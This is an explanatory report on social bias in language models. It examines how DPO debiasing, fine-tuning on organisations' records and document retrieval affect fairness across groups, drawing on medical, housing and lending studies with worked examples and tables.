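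The wording of the test sentences adds uncertainty. Few people write about "cisgender people" being unfit for work, and an unusual phrase can change a sentence's probability for reasons unrelated to prejudice. Beuk and Spanakis (2026) warn of this in *WinoQueer-NL*, a Dutch version of the benchmark, which measures how often a model assigns the stigmatising sentence the higher probability. Across 13 models, the average score was 79% for non-binary people, 74% for transgender people and 37% for gay people, differences hidden by a near-neutral overall average of 50.5%. One small Llama model scored 96% for non-binary people and 6% for gay people. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026), scores for transgender people ranged from 12% to 96% across eight models. Ovalle and colleagues' gender-diverse group also includes statements about "queer"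 and "LGBTQ" people, so a single selection rate may hide similar differences.

### A repair aimed at gender

Developers can also use DPO to reduce bias by pairing a fair answer with an unfair one. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) tested whether reducing bias this way affects groups it does not target, an effect they call bias spillover. They used post-trained versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

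The questions came from BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers nine characteristics. Half the questions are ambiguous. In one, parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the question asks who is a good preschool teacher. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The unambiguous version adds that the man has more experience and the woman has bad reviews, so the right answer is the man.

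Paraschou and colleagues trained each model on 3,847 gender questions, with the correct option as the preferred answer. They held back another 961 for testing and left every question about transgender people out of training. After training, accuracy on clear questions rose significantly for every characteristic in all three models. The table shows accuracy on ambiguous questions before and after training.

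| Ambiguous questions about | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, held back from training | 88.6% → 99.4% | 69.6% → 89.4% | 99.4% → 100% |
| Transgender people | 89.0% → 93.5% | 66.4% → 70.4% | 96.3% → 97.0% |
| Race | 88.7% → 95.3% | 68.5% → 80.1% | 94.8% → 96.3% |
| Disability | 76.9% → 79.1% | 50.8% → 46.8% | 91.1% → 95.4% |
| Sexual orientation | 92.4% → 92.3% | 73.4% → 67.8% | 94.4% → 94.2% |
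| Physical appearance | 88.8% → 77.8% | 57.6% → 43.3% | 88.1% → 85.7% |

Qwen's starting figures for transgender people and sexual orientation are recalculated from the study's other results because the printed values conflict with those results.

The three models have 27 results for characteristics the training did not target, with transgender people counted separately. On ambiguous questions, 14 of these results improved significantly, 5 got significantly worse and 8 showed no clear change. Results for physical appearance got worse in all three models, while those for disability and sexual orientation got worse only in Llama. Averaging the ambiguous and clear questions would have hidden all five declines.

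Less accuracy does not necessarily mean more prejudice. Paraschou and colleagues scored only whether an answer was right, so their results don't show whether the new mistakes followed stereotypes. The training may have made the models more likely to name a person, which raises accuracy when the facts support an answer and lowers it when they don't. On clear questions about appearance, Mistral's accuracy rose from 47% to 72%. The models were trained and tested on the same benchmark, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with its format.

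The results for transgender people deserve more attention than the study gives them. Before training, Llama was 3 points less accurate on ambiguous questions about transgender people than on the held-back gender questions, and after training the gap was 19 points. Training did not make the results for transgender people worse, but nearly all of the improvement was on the kind of question used in training. The two sets contain different questions, so the gap does not directly measure unequal treatment. It does show that a model can improve on questions about men and women while improving little on questions about transgender people.

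Spillover also occurs with methods other than DPO. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested four other debiasing methods, including fairness instructions and direct weight edits, on ten models. The methods significantly improved the score for the targeted characteristic in 20.6% of cases and significantly worsened the scores for other characteristics in 31.5%. The score combines stereotyping with the ability to recognise a sensible sentence, so some of the decline was due to lost language ability rather than added bias.

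### Testing the groups a repair leaves out

Fine-tuning on text from the affected community may reduce bias more than general training on gender. *WinoQueer* reports that fine-tuning on tweets by queer people generally reduced its bias score more than fine-tuning on news about queer issues. The same checks for spillover would apply to fine-tuning on community text.

If the housing office trains its model to treat men and women alike, it should rerun the paired notes for groups the training left out, counting transgender and non-binary applicants separately. It should also test incomplete notes, because a model that has become more willing to commit to an answer might handle complete notes well but still guess when a note doesn't say where the applicant is sleeping. If the only labels are "urgent" and "standard", the model has to guess. Adding a third label, "needs more information", would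 let the office see whether the model guesses more often for some groups than for others.

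## Fine-tuning on an organisation's own records, with evidence from medicine

When the housing office fine-tunes its model on old case files, the priority each caseworker chose becomes the answer the model learns to give. Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = −average of log p(recorded decision | file)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the decision in the record. With unlimited data, the model minimises the loss by matching past practice exactly. If caseworkers marked 30% of a certain kind of file "urgent", the model would give "urgent" a probability of 30% for such files. The loss does not depend on whether the decisions were right. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) makes the same point about mortgages, where a model trained on past approvals and denials learns the lenders' racial bias along with their criteria.

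An organisation can also choose a target that only approximates what it cares about. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) cites a widely used algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were. Because past spending on Black patients was lower, the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than equally ill white patients.

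### How a 10-point gap can become a 23-point gap

In a hypothetical hospital, doctors decide whom to refer to a pain clinic. Groups A and B are the same size and equally ill, but the doctors have referred 40% of group A and 30% of group B. The patient files include postcodes but not race. In group A, 90% live in the north of the city, and in group B, 90% live in the south.

A model fine-tuned on these files can still learn the difference, because postcode is a proxy, a feature that partly reveals someone's group. The past referral rate was 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 30% = 39% in the north and 31% in the south. Symptoms also affect each patient's score, so suppose the scores in each district follow a bell curve centred on that district's past rate, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The hospital refers everyone who scores above 39%, which is about as many patients as the doctors used to refer.

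| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' past referrals | 40.0% | 30.0% | 10.0 points |
| Model's average score | 38.2% | 31.8% | 6.4 points |
| Referrals with a cut-off of 39% | 47.1% | 24.1% | 23.0 points |
| Referrals with a cut-off of 50% | 12.5% | 3.9% | 8.6 points |

The gap in scores is smaller than the gap in the records because postcode is an imperfect guide to group. The cut-off then widens the gap, because many patients score close to 39% and losing 8 points for a southern postcode puts a large number of them below the cut-off. If the hospital held a lottery in which each patient's chance equalled their score, the gap would stay at 6.4 points.

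At a cut-off of 50% the gap shrinks to 8.6 points, but patients in group A are now three times as likely to get a referral. A language model that can answer only "refer" or "don't refer", and always gives its more probable answer, applies this cut-off even if nobody at the hospital chose it.

Deleting the postcode would help only until the model learned another proxy, such as the name of a local surgery. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested a method for correcting every decision that appeared to depend on an explicit proxy for sex or race. On Adult, a standard dataset about people's incomes, this raised the ratio between the two sexes' selection rates from 0.08 to 0.45, where 1 would mean equal rates. The remaining difference came from features that look like merit, such as education and hours worked.

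### Pretraining or the organisation's records?

All the bias in the hospital example comes from the hospital's records, but Yahia and colleagues traced most stereotypes to pretraining and concluded that developers have to remove them at that stage. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) argue almost the opposite in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*.

The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, for two tasks. One was to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The other was to judge whether comments on Wikipedia discussion pages were toxic, using almost 130,000 comments that people had labelled. Before fine-tuning, the researchers added random noise to the word representations in some copies of BERT. In other copies, they replaced all the weights with random numbers, which erased the pretraining. Neither change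 consistently altered the bias of the fine-tuned classifiers.

They then estimated how well two things predicted that bias. For occupations, the formula was:

log(accuracy for women / accuracy for men) = a + b₁ × (association in the pretrained model) + b₂ × (share of women in the fine-tuning data)

Accuracy here is how often the classifier recognises people who have the occupation. The association is how much more readily the pretrained model links the occupation with "she" than with "he". The effect of the fine-tuning data, b₂, was larger than b₁ in both tasks, although the paper shows the two only in a chart, without values. The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a one-unit change in the share of women means going from none to all, a much larger step than a one-unit change in the association, and the paper doesn't mention putting the two on a common scale.

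According to the paper's abstract, even slight changes to co-occurrence rates (how often words appear together) in the fine-tuning data had a significant effect on bias. In the experiments, however, balancing the numbers of women's and men's biographies within each occupation left the pretrained model's bias unchanged, while removing the 75 words that BERT represented as closest to "he" and "she" reduced it in every occupation. In the toxicity task, deleting words such as "gay" from the data helped only the version without pretraining, and only when every mention was removed. Pretrained BERT still classed the word "gay" on its own as toxic, which Baksi and colleagues attribute to pretraining.

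That last result is evidence against the claim in the paper's title. Random noise is also not much like a repair, which would target the biased associations and leave the rest of the model unchanged. So the study shows that fine-tuning data can matter a great deal, but not that repairs before fine-tuning are useless.

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) offers a third explanation. It attributes the biased language of ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT trained further on hospital notes, mainly to amplification inside the model rather than to the notes. But the model had already been trained on a great deal of other text, and associations missing from the notes could have come from that text.

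The training method may explain some of the disagreement. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, so it probably preserves more of what the model learned in pretraining. BERT has only about 110 million weights, and hundreds of thousands of examples can change them thoroughly. If a hospital uses LoRA to adapt a large model on a few thousand files, more of the model's bias may therefore come from pretraining than if the hospital retrained a small classifier on its whole archive.

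### How medical models treat patients before local adaptation

A hospital needs to know how the model behaves without its records to find out what they add. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this kind in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*. They wrote 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each. One version gave no social details, and the others described the same patient as, for example, Black, unhoused or high-income. Nine models answered questions about urgency, further tests, treatment and mental health assessment, producing over 1.7 million outputs.

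*Same child, different risk* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models more often directed patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care or invasive procedures, without clinical justification. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as the clinical details warranted. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) also reports that the models recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients. For the three marginalised groups, the problem was mostly too much intervention. Invasive procedures carry risks, and a needless psychiatric referral can delay the search for a physical cause.

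*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar but smaller effect. Ten models answered questions about 100 simulated patients with digestive complaints. Calling the patient Black and unhoused multiplied the odds of a mental health referral by 1.63, and calling the patient a Black transgender woman multiplied them by 1.50. If 20% of unlabelled patients got a referral, about 29% of those labelled Black and unhoused would get one.

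Some differences of this kind could be medically justified. A doctor might admit an unhoused patient with pneumonia, when a housed patient could go home, because the unhoused patient has nowhere warm to recover. But lack of housing wouldn't justify a psychiatric assessment for a sprained ankle. Omar and colleagues partly accounted for justified differences by also comparing the models' answers with a physician baseline.

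A model's use of group labels is harder to judge when a disease is more common in some groups than in others. Wang and colleagues asked seven recent models, including GPT-5.3 Instant and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which of two ten-year-olds had the higher risk of obesity when "all other conditions are equal". The models chose the child from the low-income household in 40 of 42 decisions, and most of them usually chose a Black or Hispanic child over a white one. Obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children in the United States, so these answers are defensible as statements about averages. They are much less useful to a doctor who already knows what a particular child eats and how well the child sleeps. A group label can justify a different decision only if it adds relevant information that the patient's file lacks.

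These experiments tested only finished models, so they cannot show whether adapting a model amplifies bias. Their cases also included a label such as "unhoused", whereas a model trained on a hospital's records might respond to the way doctors there write about unhoused patients.

Two studies from 2026 help explain when such differences appear. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) gave ten models descriptions of patients with possible anorexia. When the symptoms were clear, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whoever the patient was. When the symptoms were ambiguous, they diagnosed depression in 62% of Black patients, 71% of Latine patients and 24.8% of white patients. They never diagnosed depression in white women in 720 attempts. That result is so extreme that another team should try to reproduce it. Most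 of the models were old when the study appeared, but the pattern suggests an audit limited to textbook cases could miss a large bias.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found almost no difference by race or sex. They tested 24 configurations of 17 models on descriptions of patients in pain, indicating race and sex through either labels or names. None of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests, and all the differences in pain ratings were smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids were less certain, because the first of their two studies could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model affected the results far more than the patient's race or sex. One configuration chose the higher opioid dose for the same white man in 6% of responses,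 and another did so in 93%.

Young and Matthews also stress that models can give different answers to the same prompt. They cite a test of six clinical models in which between 2.5% and 23.7% of repeated answers differed. If 10% of a model's answers change when an auditor swaps a patient's race, and 10% also change when the auditor repeats the original prompt, the test has not shown that race affects the answers.

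### One model before and after training on nurses' decisions

Few studies test the same model before and after training on real decision records, and none appears to use benefits files. In the most direct medical example, Aljohani and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to assign children in an emergency department to one of five levels of urgency. The training data contained 117,247 case descriptions written by a language model, each paired with the level a nurse had assigned, plus 245 cases in the style of a triage handbook.

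The researchers then added one phrase at a time, such as "Uninsured; no coverage for medical services", to 352 real cases and checked whether the model's answer changed. The prompt told the model to ignore such details. The original and fine-tuned versions each gave the same answer all five times they were asked the same question, so random variation can't explain the changes. Across all the phrases, 16.02% of answers changed before fine-tuning and 5.27% changed after it.

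That figure measures how stable the model's answers are, not how equally it treats groups. If "insured" and "uninsured" both lowered children's urgency ratings by the same amount, many answers would change but there would be no gap between the groups. The table below uses the paper's detailed results to calculate the gaps. Each figure is the percentage of cases that moved to a less urgent level minus the percentage that moved to a more urgent one.

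| Phrases compared | Before fine-tuning | Gap | After fine-tuning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White / Black | +1.7 / +2.0 | 0.3 | +2.0 / +0.9 | 1.1 |
| Speaks English / needs an interpreter | +9.4 / −8.2 | 17.6 | +2.8 / +2.0 | 0.9 |
| Commercial insurance / uninsured | +17.0 / +9.4 | 7.7 | +6.8 / +2.3 | 4.5 |
| High-income / low-income area | +12.8 / −5.4 | 18.2 | +2.8 / −0.6 | 3.4 |
| Stable housing / homeless | +17.6 / −13.1 | 30.7 | +2.3 / −1.4 | 3.7 |

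Before fine-tuning, the model treated homeless children, poorer children and those who needed an interpreter as more urgent than other children with the same symptoms. Fine-tuning on the nurses' decisions removed most of these gaps, but more than half of the insurance gap remained. The gap between Black and white children was one case in 352 before fine-tuning and four cases in the opposite direction afterwards, too few to interpret.

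A model could also pass this test by ignoring every detail added to a case. Aljohani and colleagues checked for this by adding symptoms that should raise a child's urgency. The original model moved 85.8% of cases to a more urgent level when the child was having a seizure, and the fine-tuned model moved all of them. For severe pain, the figure rose from 63.9% to 89.8%. Fine-tuning had made the model more responsive to symptoms while reducing the effect of social details.

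But the experiment does not show that the nurses' decisions were fair. The researchers list symptoms, vital signs and medical history among the hospital data, but not race, language or insurance, so the model had little chance to link phrases about them to urgency. If nurses had underrated some children's pain, the model could have learned to do the same from how the notes described those children, and adding "uninsured" to a case wouldn't reveal it. Aljohani and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have inherited biases from the nurses' labels. They also repeated the audit on 245 handbook-style cases and got similar results, but the fine-tuning data included the same number of such cases, so the model may have seen them before.

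Training on medical text in general does not reliably give this benefit. One version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, changed its answer in 41% of the same tests. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) also cites evidence that medically tuned models are not reliably less biased than others.

### What lending studies add

The closest comparison in lending is between two related models. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, took 8,373 real mortgage applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They showed each application to the models twice, once with the original area's figures and once with those of a mostly white area of similar income, keeping the applicant's own finances the same. Llama 3.1 8B denied applications more often when they had the original area's figures, by 12.0 percentage points on average. The gap was 8.8 points for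 a related model that another developer had fine-tuned for finance.

Despite this apparent improvement, the finance model gave more suspect reasons for its denials. Among applications from Hispanic areas in New York that it denied in both versions, it cited insufficient cash for 35.3% of the originals and 18.0% of the white-area versions. It also cited credit history more often for several minority areas, even though the prompts contained no credit information. The finance model was trained on general financial material, so the comparison cannot show what training on a lender's records would do. The prompts also left out credit scores and savings, which may have led all the models to rely more heavily on the neighbourhood.

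Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *Accept or Deny?*, tested two other finance-tuned models on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States. They did not test the base model for those two, so their results can't separate the effect of the tuning from how the base model already behaved.

### A repair that helped one comparison and reversed another

Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024), in *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-4o mini to make it fairer. They took difficult cases from a medical journal, each with four possible answers, and varied the patient's gender and ethnicity while keeping the illness the same. They trained the model to give the correct answer on 1,409 of these examples, balanced across groups. The correct answers came from the journal, whereas training on hospital records would have used past decisions about real patients.

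The table shows the model's accuracy for each group, in percentage points above or below its accuracy on versions that didn't state the patient's gender or ethnicity.

| Patient described as | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Female | +2.49 | −2.49 |
| Male | +0.93 | −3.49 |
| Arab | −0.98 | +5.48 |
| Asian | −3.47 | +2.51 |
| Black | +2.48 | −2.44 |
| Hispanic | −1.49 | +2.51 |
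| White | −3.47 | +1.52 |

Benkirane and colleagues report that fine-tuning reduced gender bias. Their summary measure, which is zero when errors show no skew, went from −0.25 to −0.02. The accuracy gap between women and men shrank more modestly, from 1.56 points to 1.00. Accuracy for both groups also went from slightly above that for patients of unstated gender to below it.

Fine-tuning took the model from being about 6 points more accurate for Black patients than for white ones to about 4 points less accurate. The spread between the best-served and worst-served ethnic groups widened from 5.95 points to 7.92. Each figure comes from a single round of fine-tuning, so some of these changes could be chance. But every ethnic group's figure moved by at least 4 points, while the gender gap was only 1.56 points before fine-tuning.

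The researchers also fine-tuned a second copy of the model to write explanations. They measured whether the language of each explanation leaned masculine or feminine, using the difference between pairs of sentences that differed only in gender. For female patients, one bias score fell from 3.02 to 0.13, while another measure went from a feminine lean of 0.24 to a masculine lean of 0.08. Explanations for every ethnic group became more masculine, most of all for Black and Hispanic patients. In dermatology the bias score fell from 0.50 to 0.01, but in cardiology the masculine lean grew from 1.24 to 1.94. A slightly masculine explanation is a minor fault compared with a missed diagnosis, but a hospital that looked only at the average for women would not have seen these side effects.

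### Balanced data, counterfactual copies and tests after tuning

Balancing the data can mean equalising either the number of patients in each group or the decisions made about them. The invented hospital already has equal numbers of patients from groups A and B, yet its records show referral rates of 40% and 30%. Baksi and colleagues likewise saw no improvement when they equalised the numbers of biographies. The hospital could instead give more weight to referred patients from group B and less to those from group A until both groups have a weighted referral rate of 35%. Postcode would then no longer predict referral. But this requires knowing each patient's group, and it is fair only if the groups are equally ill, because equal rates would still underserve group B if it were sicker.

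Balanced examples can also go in the prompt, without fine-tuning. Azime and colleagues gave models up to eight past loan decisions, half about men and half about women. The examples improved the models' predictions by 4.9% to 59.6%, depending on the test, but their effect on fairness varied between datasets.

A counterfactual copy repeats a record with the group cue changed and the decision left as it was. If the hospital enters every file twice, once with a northern postcode and once with a southern one, both districts have a referral rate of 35% and the postcode no longer helps predict referral. The copies don't correct wrong decisions. If doctors wrongly turned away a patient from the south, the training data now repeats that mistake for the north. Any proxy for district that the hospital forgets to change also keeps its effect.

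The measured results of this approach range from mixed to good. Benkirane and colleagues used counterfactual versions of their cases and still reversed the gap between Black and white patients. In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (2025), fine-tuning three small models to resist biased prompts raised their resistance scores in all seven categories tested, with the largest gains for age, profession and ability. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B's scores still ranged from 61.0 to 99.7 across categories. These tests covered biased prompts in general, so a hospital can't assume that the gains would carry over to referrals.

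Testing after fine-tuning can stop a hospital from deploying a model that has become worse, though it doesn't reduce bias. The studies above suggest including ambiguous cases as well as clear ones, repeating prompts to measure random variation, and adding symptoms to check that the model still responds to illness. The hospital should run the same tests on the original model and calculate the gap in referrals at the cut-off it will use.

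An audit should also compare the reasons the model gives. Agarwal and colleagues found that Mistral 7B denied mortgages at almost the same rate in minority and white areas, so it would have passed an audit of decisions alone. The model denied some applications from Hispanic areas in New York both in their original form and when the area was changed to a white one. For these, it gave the reason as "Other" for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the white-area versions. Applicants can't tell from "Other" what to fix or dispute. Instructions to be fair did not reliably help. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to disregard the neighbourhood cut its gap in denials from 12.0 points to 5.6, but asking it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1.

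Paired tests can still miss a bias that entered through the decisions in the records. To check for this, the hospital could remove the original decision, the postcode and other signs of the patient's group from a sample of old files, then ask doctors to judge whether each patient needed a referral. In the invented example, they would find that equal shares of groups A and B had needed one, although the records show referral rates of 40% and 30%. The hospital could then fine-tune on the new judgements instead of the old ones.

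## Retrieved documents and stored memories

An organisation can also leave the model's weights unchanged and have the model retrieve records as needed. A prejudiced passage in the housing office's files is then easy to delete once someone finds it. Until then, it can influence the answer about every applicant whose note causes the model to retrieve it.

### Collection, search and answer

A retrieval system has three parts, and each can carry bias. The collection may describe some groups differently from others. If caseworkers used the word "difficult" mostly about residents of one hostel, searches for that hostel will keep returning it. The search can also pick a skewed sample from a balanced collection. It often converts the note and each document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the documents closest to the note. Changing only the applicant's name can therefore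 change what the model reads. Finally, the model that writes the answer has its own associations and may rely too heavily on the documents.

Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) measured all three parts in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They asked models 220 questions about which of two historical figures, a man and a woman, had an impact in an occupation, such as Plato or Susanne Langer in philosophy. Both answers were acceptable. The documents were opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies. The percentages below are converted from the study's bias scores.

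| Part of the system | Share male |
|---|---|
| Biographies in the collection | 75% |
| Top search results | 90% |
| Answers from Llama 3.1 8B without retrieval | 54% |
| Answers from Llama 3.1 8B with the top search result | 90% |

The search increased the collection's imbalance by about 15 points, and the model's answers then matched the search results. The model was following the prompt's instruction to answer from the documents. Still, it was nearly balanced without the documents, and it chose men nine times out of ten when given one short biography per question.

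### A collection built from stereotypes

Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, controlled which documents the model could retrieve. They combined nine datasets into 64,142 single-sentence documents about gender, age, race or religion. The datasets pair stereotypes with reversed versions, such as a claim that women can't drive and the same claim about men. They used these pairs to build a stereotyped collection, a reversed one and a mixed one. The model received ten retrieved documents with each question.

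The questions came from BBQ, the multiple-choice benchmark that Paraschou and colleagues used to test for bias spillover. On an ambiguous question, the right answer is that there isn't enough information. Zhang and colleagues scored bias on these questions as follows:

bias score = 100 × (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) / all ambiguous questions

If a model gives 20 stereotyped and 8 counter-stereotyped answers to 100 questions, it scores 12. A model that always gives the stereotyped answer scores 100. A score of zero can mean that the model never guesses or that it guesses equally often in both directions.

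With the stereotyped collection, the gender score rose in all 16 models. It went from −0.5 to 12.2 in Qwen-72B-Instruct and from 2.1 to 9.7 in o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In ten models, the confidence intervals with and without retrieval did not overlap. One question described a boy and a girl who were new to a maths class and asked who did poorly. Without documents, a smaller Qwen model answered that it couldn't tell, but it chose the girl after retrieving a claim that boys are better at maths.

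The models gave these answers even though the prompt called the documents "social impressions" that might contain stereotypes and told the models to focus on the question. A housing office would more likely present its files as reliable, which could strengthen the effect.

The score also depended on the mix of documents. In Qwen-7B-Instruct, it was 10.2 when every document in the collection was reversed, 15.4 when half were stereotyped and 24.0 when all were. Stereotypes about one trait also affected answers to questions about other traits. The same model's score on questions about physical appearance rose from 10.8 to 23.5, although no documents in the collection had been chosen for that trait. For questions about nationality, about two thirds of the retrieved documents were about race.

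These documents came from datasets made to measure bias, not from an organisation's files, and 2,617 of them came from the source material for BBQ itself. Few sentences in a real archive would be so blunt or match the question so closely. The results show that documents can sway a model, but not how much ordinary case files would sway it.

### Clear evidence and reversed documents

The effect was much weaker when the question contained the answer. For these questions, Zhang and colleagues took accuracy when the correct answer fits a stereotype and subtracted accuracy when it goes against one. With stereotyped documents, this gap went from 1.2 to −0.5 in Qwen-72B-Instruct and from −4.6 to −3.8 in o4-mini. Only three of the 16 models showed a clear change.

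A plausible reason is that a model doesn't need retrieved text when the question identifies who was taking notes at a meeting. When that detail is missing, a retrieved stereotype may be the only text that favours either person. The housing office should therefore expect more trouble with notes that omit important facts, such as where the applicant is sleeping.

Reversed documents work in the same way but favour the other answer. They lowered the gender score in 13 of the 16 models compared with no retrieval, and six models ended with scores below zero. The accuracy figures in the table below, for Qwen-72B-Instruct on ambiguous gender questions, show why adding counter-stereotypes to a biased archive would be a mistake. The middle two columns are calculated from the published scores and accuracy, assuming that every wrong answer named one of the two people.

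| Documents | Correctly answered "can't tell" | Stereotyped answers | Counter-stereotyped answers | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0.6% | 1.1% | −0.5 |
| Stereotyped | 86.2% | 13.0% | 0.8% | 12.2 |
| Mixed | 89.4% | 8.2% | 2.4% | 5.8 |
| Reversed | 84.1% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 0.8 |

With reversed documents, the score was close to zero, but the model gave about 13 times as many stereotyped answers as it did without documents. It now guessed in 16% of cases, and its stereotyped and counter-stereotyped guesses nearly cancelled out in the score. An office that looked only at the score would think the problem was solved.

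### Ordinary web pages and model size

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, used ordinary web pages and Wikipedia instead of sentences chosen for their bias. They asked seven models whether they agreed with each of 1,000 stereotyped statements. The table gives the rate of agreement without retrieval and with three web passages found by a search that matches meaning.

| Model | No retrieval | Web pages |
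|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9% | 25.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.8% | 22.6% |
| GLM-4-Flash | 13.2% | 5.7% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Retrieval increased agreement in the three smallest models and reduced it in the other four. The two Llama 3 models are the best pair to compare because they came from the same developer and had the same rate of agreement without retrieval. Very small models can lose track of a question after several long passages, which may explain some of the 1B model's large increase.

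Larger models had no such protection against the stereotyped collection. Qwen-72B-Instruct's score rose by 12.7 points, the second-largest increase among the 16 models. The documents may explain the difference, because a web search for a stereotype can return pages that criticise it, while a collection made up only of stereotypes contains no criticism. A larger model is probably better at distinguishing criticism from endorsement. The statements in *The Other Side of the Coin* were also openly prejudiced, which made them easier to recognise than an ambiguous question about a maths class.

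Removing prejudiced documents may not be enough to prevent biased answers. According to the summary by Zhang and colleagues, Hu and colleagues reported in 2024 that even a fully censored collection could lead to biased answers. One possible reason is that a model is less likely to decline a question when it has documents of any kind. In the experiment with historical figures, Gemma 2 declined to choose between the man and the woman in 97% of questions when it had no documents, but in only 15% when it had one biography. The biography can have this effect without containing any prejudice, because it gives the model a text to answer from.

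### Filtering and reranking

Filtering removes documents before the model answers. In the version tested in *The Other Side of the Coin*, the model first judges whether each retrieved document could introduce bias and rejects those that could. It then rechecks the rejected documents and restores any that are essential to the answer.

With web pages, filtering cut Llama 3 8B's agreement with stereotypes from 25.0% to 4.2%. Its accuracy on a separate set of factual questions barely changed, from 21.4% to 21.0%. In the 1B model, agreement fell from 57.1% to 4.4%, but accuracy dropped from 11.9% to 11.3%, almost back to its 11.2% without retrieval. Agreement rose in Mistral 7B, from 39.6% to 42.6%, and in GPT-4o mini, from 22.6% to 25.6%.

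These failures may have different causes. Mistral agreed with a third of the stereotypes without any retrieved documents, so it may be bad at identifying biased ones. GPT-4o mini agreed less often when it had web pages, so filtering may have removed pages that were helping. The office could use a different model as the filter, but it would still need to test the whole system.

Reranking keeps the collection as it is and changes which documents the model reads and in what order. Zhao and colleagues first ran each model on many different mixes of documents and found that a simple formula often predicted the balance of its answers. For two documents, it is:

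lean of the answers = model's own lean + w₁ × lean of first documents + w₂ × lean of second documents

A lean of −1 means all men, +1 means all women, and 0 is an even split. The weights w₁ and w₂ measure how much the model relies on the document in each position. Suppose a model's own lean is −0.1 and its weights are 0.5 and 0.3. If every document is about a man, the answers will have a lean of −0.9. If 60% of the documents in the first position and half of those in the second are about women, the documents' leans are +0.2 and 0, and the answers will have a lean of 0. The reranking method searches for the most relevant documents that keep the predicted lean between −0.1 and 0.1.

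This brought Llama's lean from −0.80 to 0.02 with two documents per question. The documents' relevance was 0.885, on a scale from 0 (the least relevant of 20 candidates) to 1 (the most relevant). Relevance was lost mainly because biographies of women were scarce. With five documents, relevance was 0.988, but a lean of −0.13 remained. Gemma's lean improved less, from −0.42 to −0.25 with five documents. The study couldn't measure any loss of accuracy because its questions had no single right answer.

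Reranking is better suited to a system that suggests historical figures than to one that ranks housing applicants, because it needs documents labelled by group and is meant to produce an even split between groups. Housing eligibility rules are the same for men and women, and an applicant's own file is relevant whatever group it mentions.

### Prompts compared with DPO

Zhang and colleagues tried three prompt-based remedies. In one, the model saw four worked examples of unbiased answers. In another, GPT-3.5 condensed the retrieved documents into a neutral summary. The third was a two-stage prompt, in which the model first answered with placeholders in place of the social groups, then answered again with an instruction to ignore stereotypes. Separately, they used DPO to train models on 8,000 dialogues, each with a less biased and a more biased reply. The table gives the gender score on ambiguous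 questions with stereotyped documents. A dash marks a combination they did not test.

| Model | No remedy | Worked examples | Neutral summary | Two-stage prompt | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14.5 | 25.2 | 6.4 | 0.0 | – |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 24.0 | 21.8 | 18.3 | 23.0 | 21.7 |
| Qwen-14B | 14.0 | 13.6 | 9.5 | 20.4 | – |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 4.6 | 2.4 | −3.4 | 16.8 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 14.7 | – | – | – | 10.1 |

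Zhang and colleagues conclude that DPO is more robust than prompting. They reason that ten biased documents can outweigh the examples and instructions in the same input, whereas DPO changes the model's weights and so applies regardless of what the model reads. DPO reduced the score in all three models they trained, while two of the prompt methods sometimes increased it.

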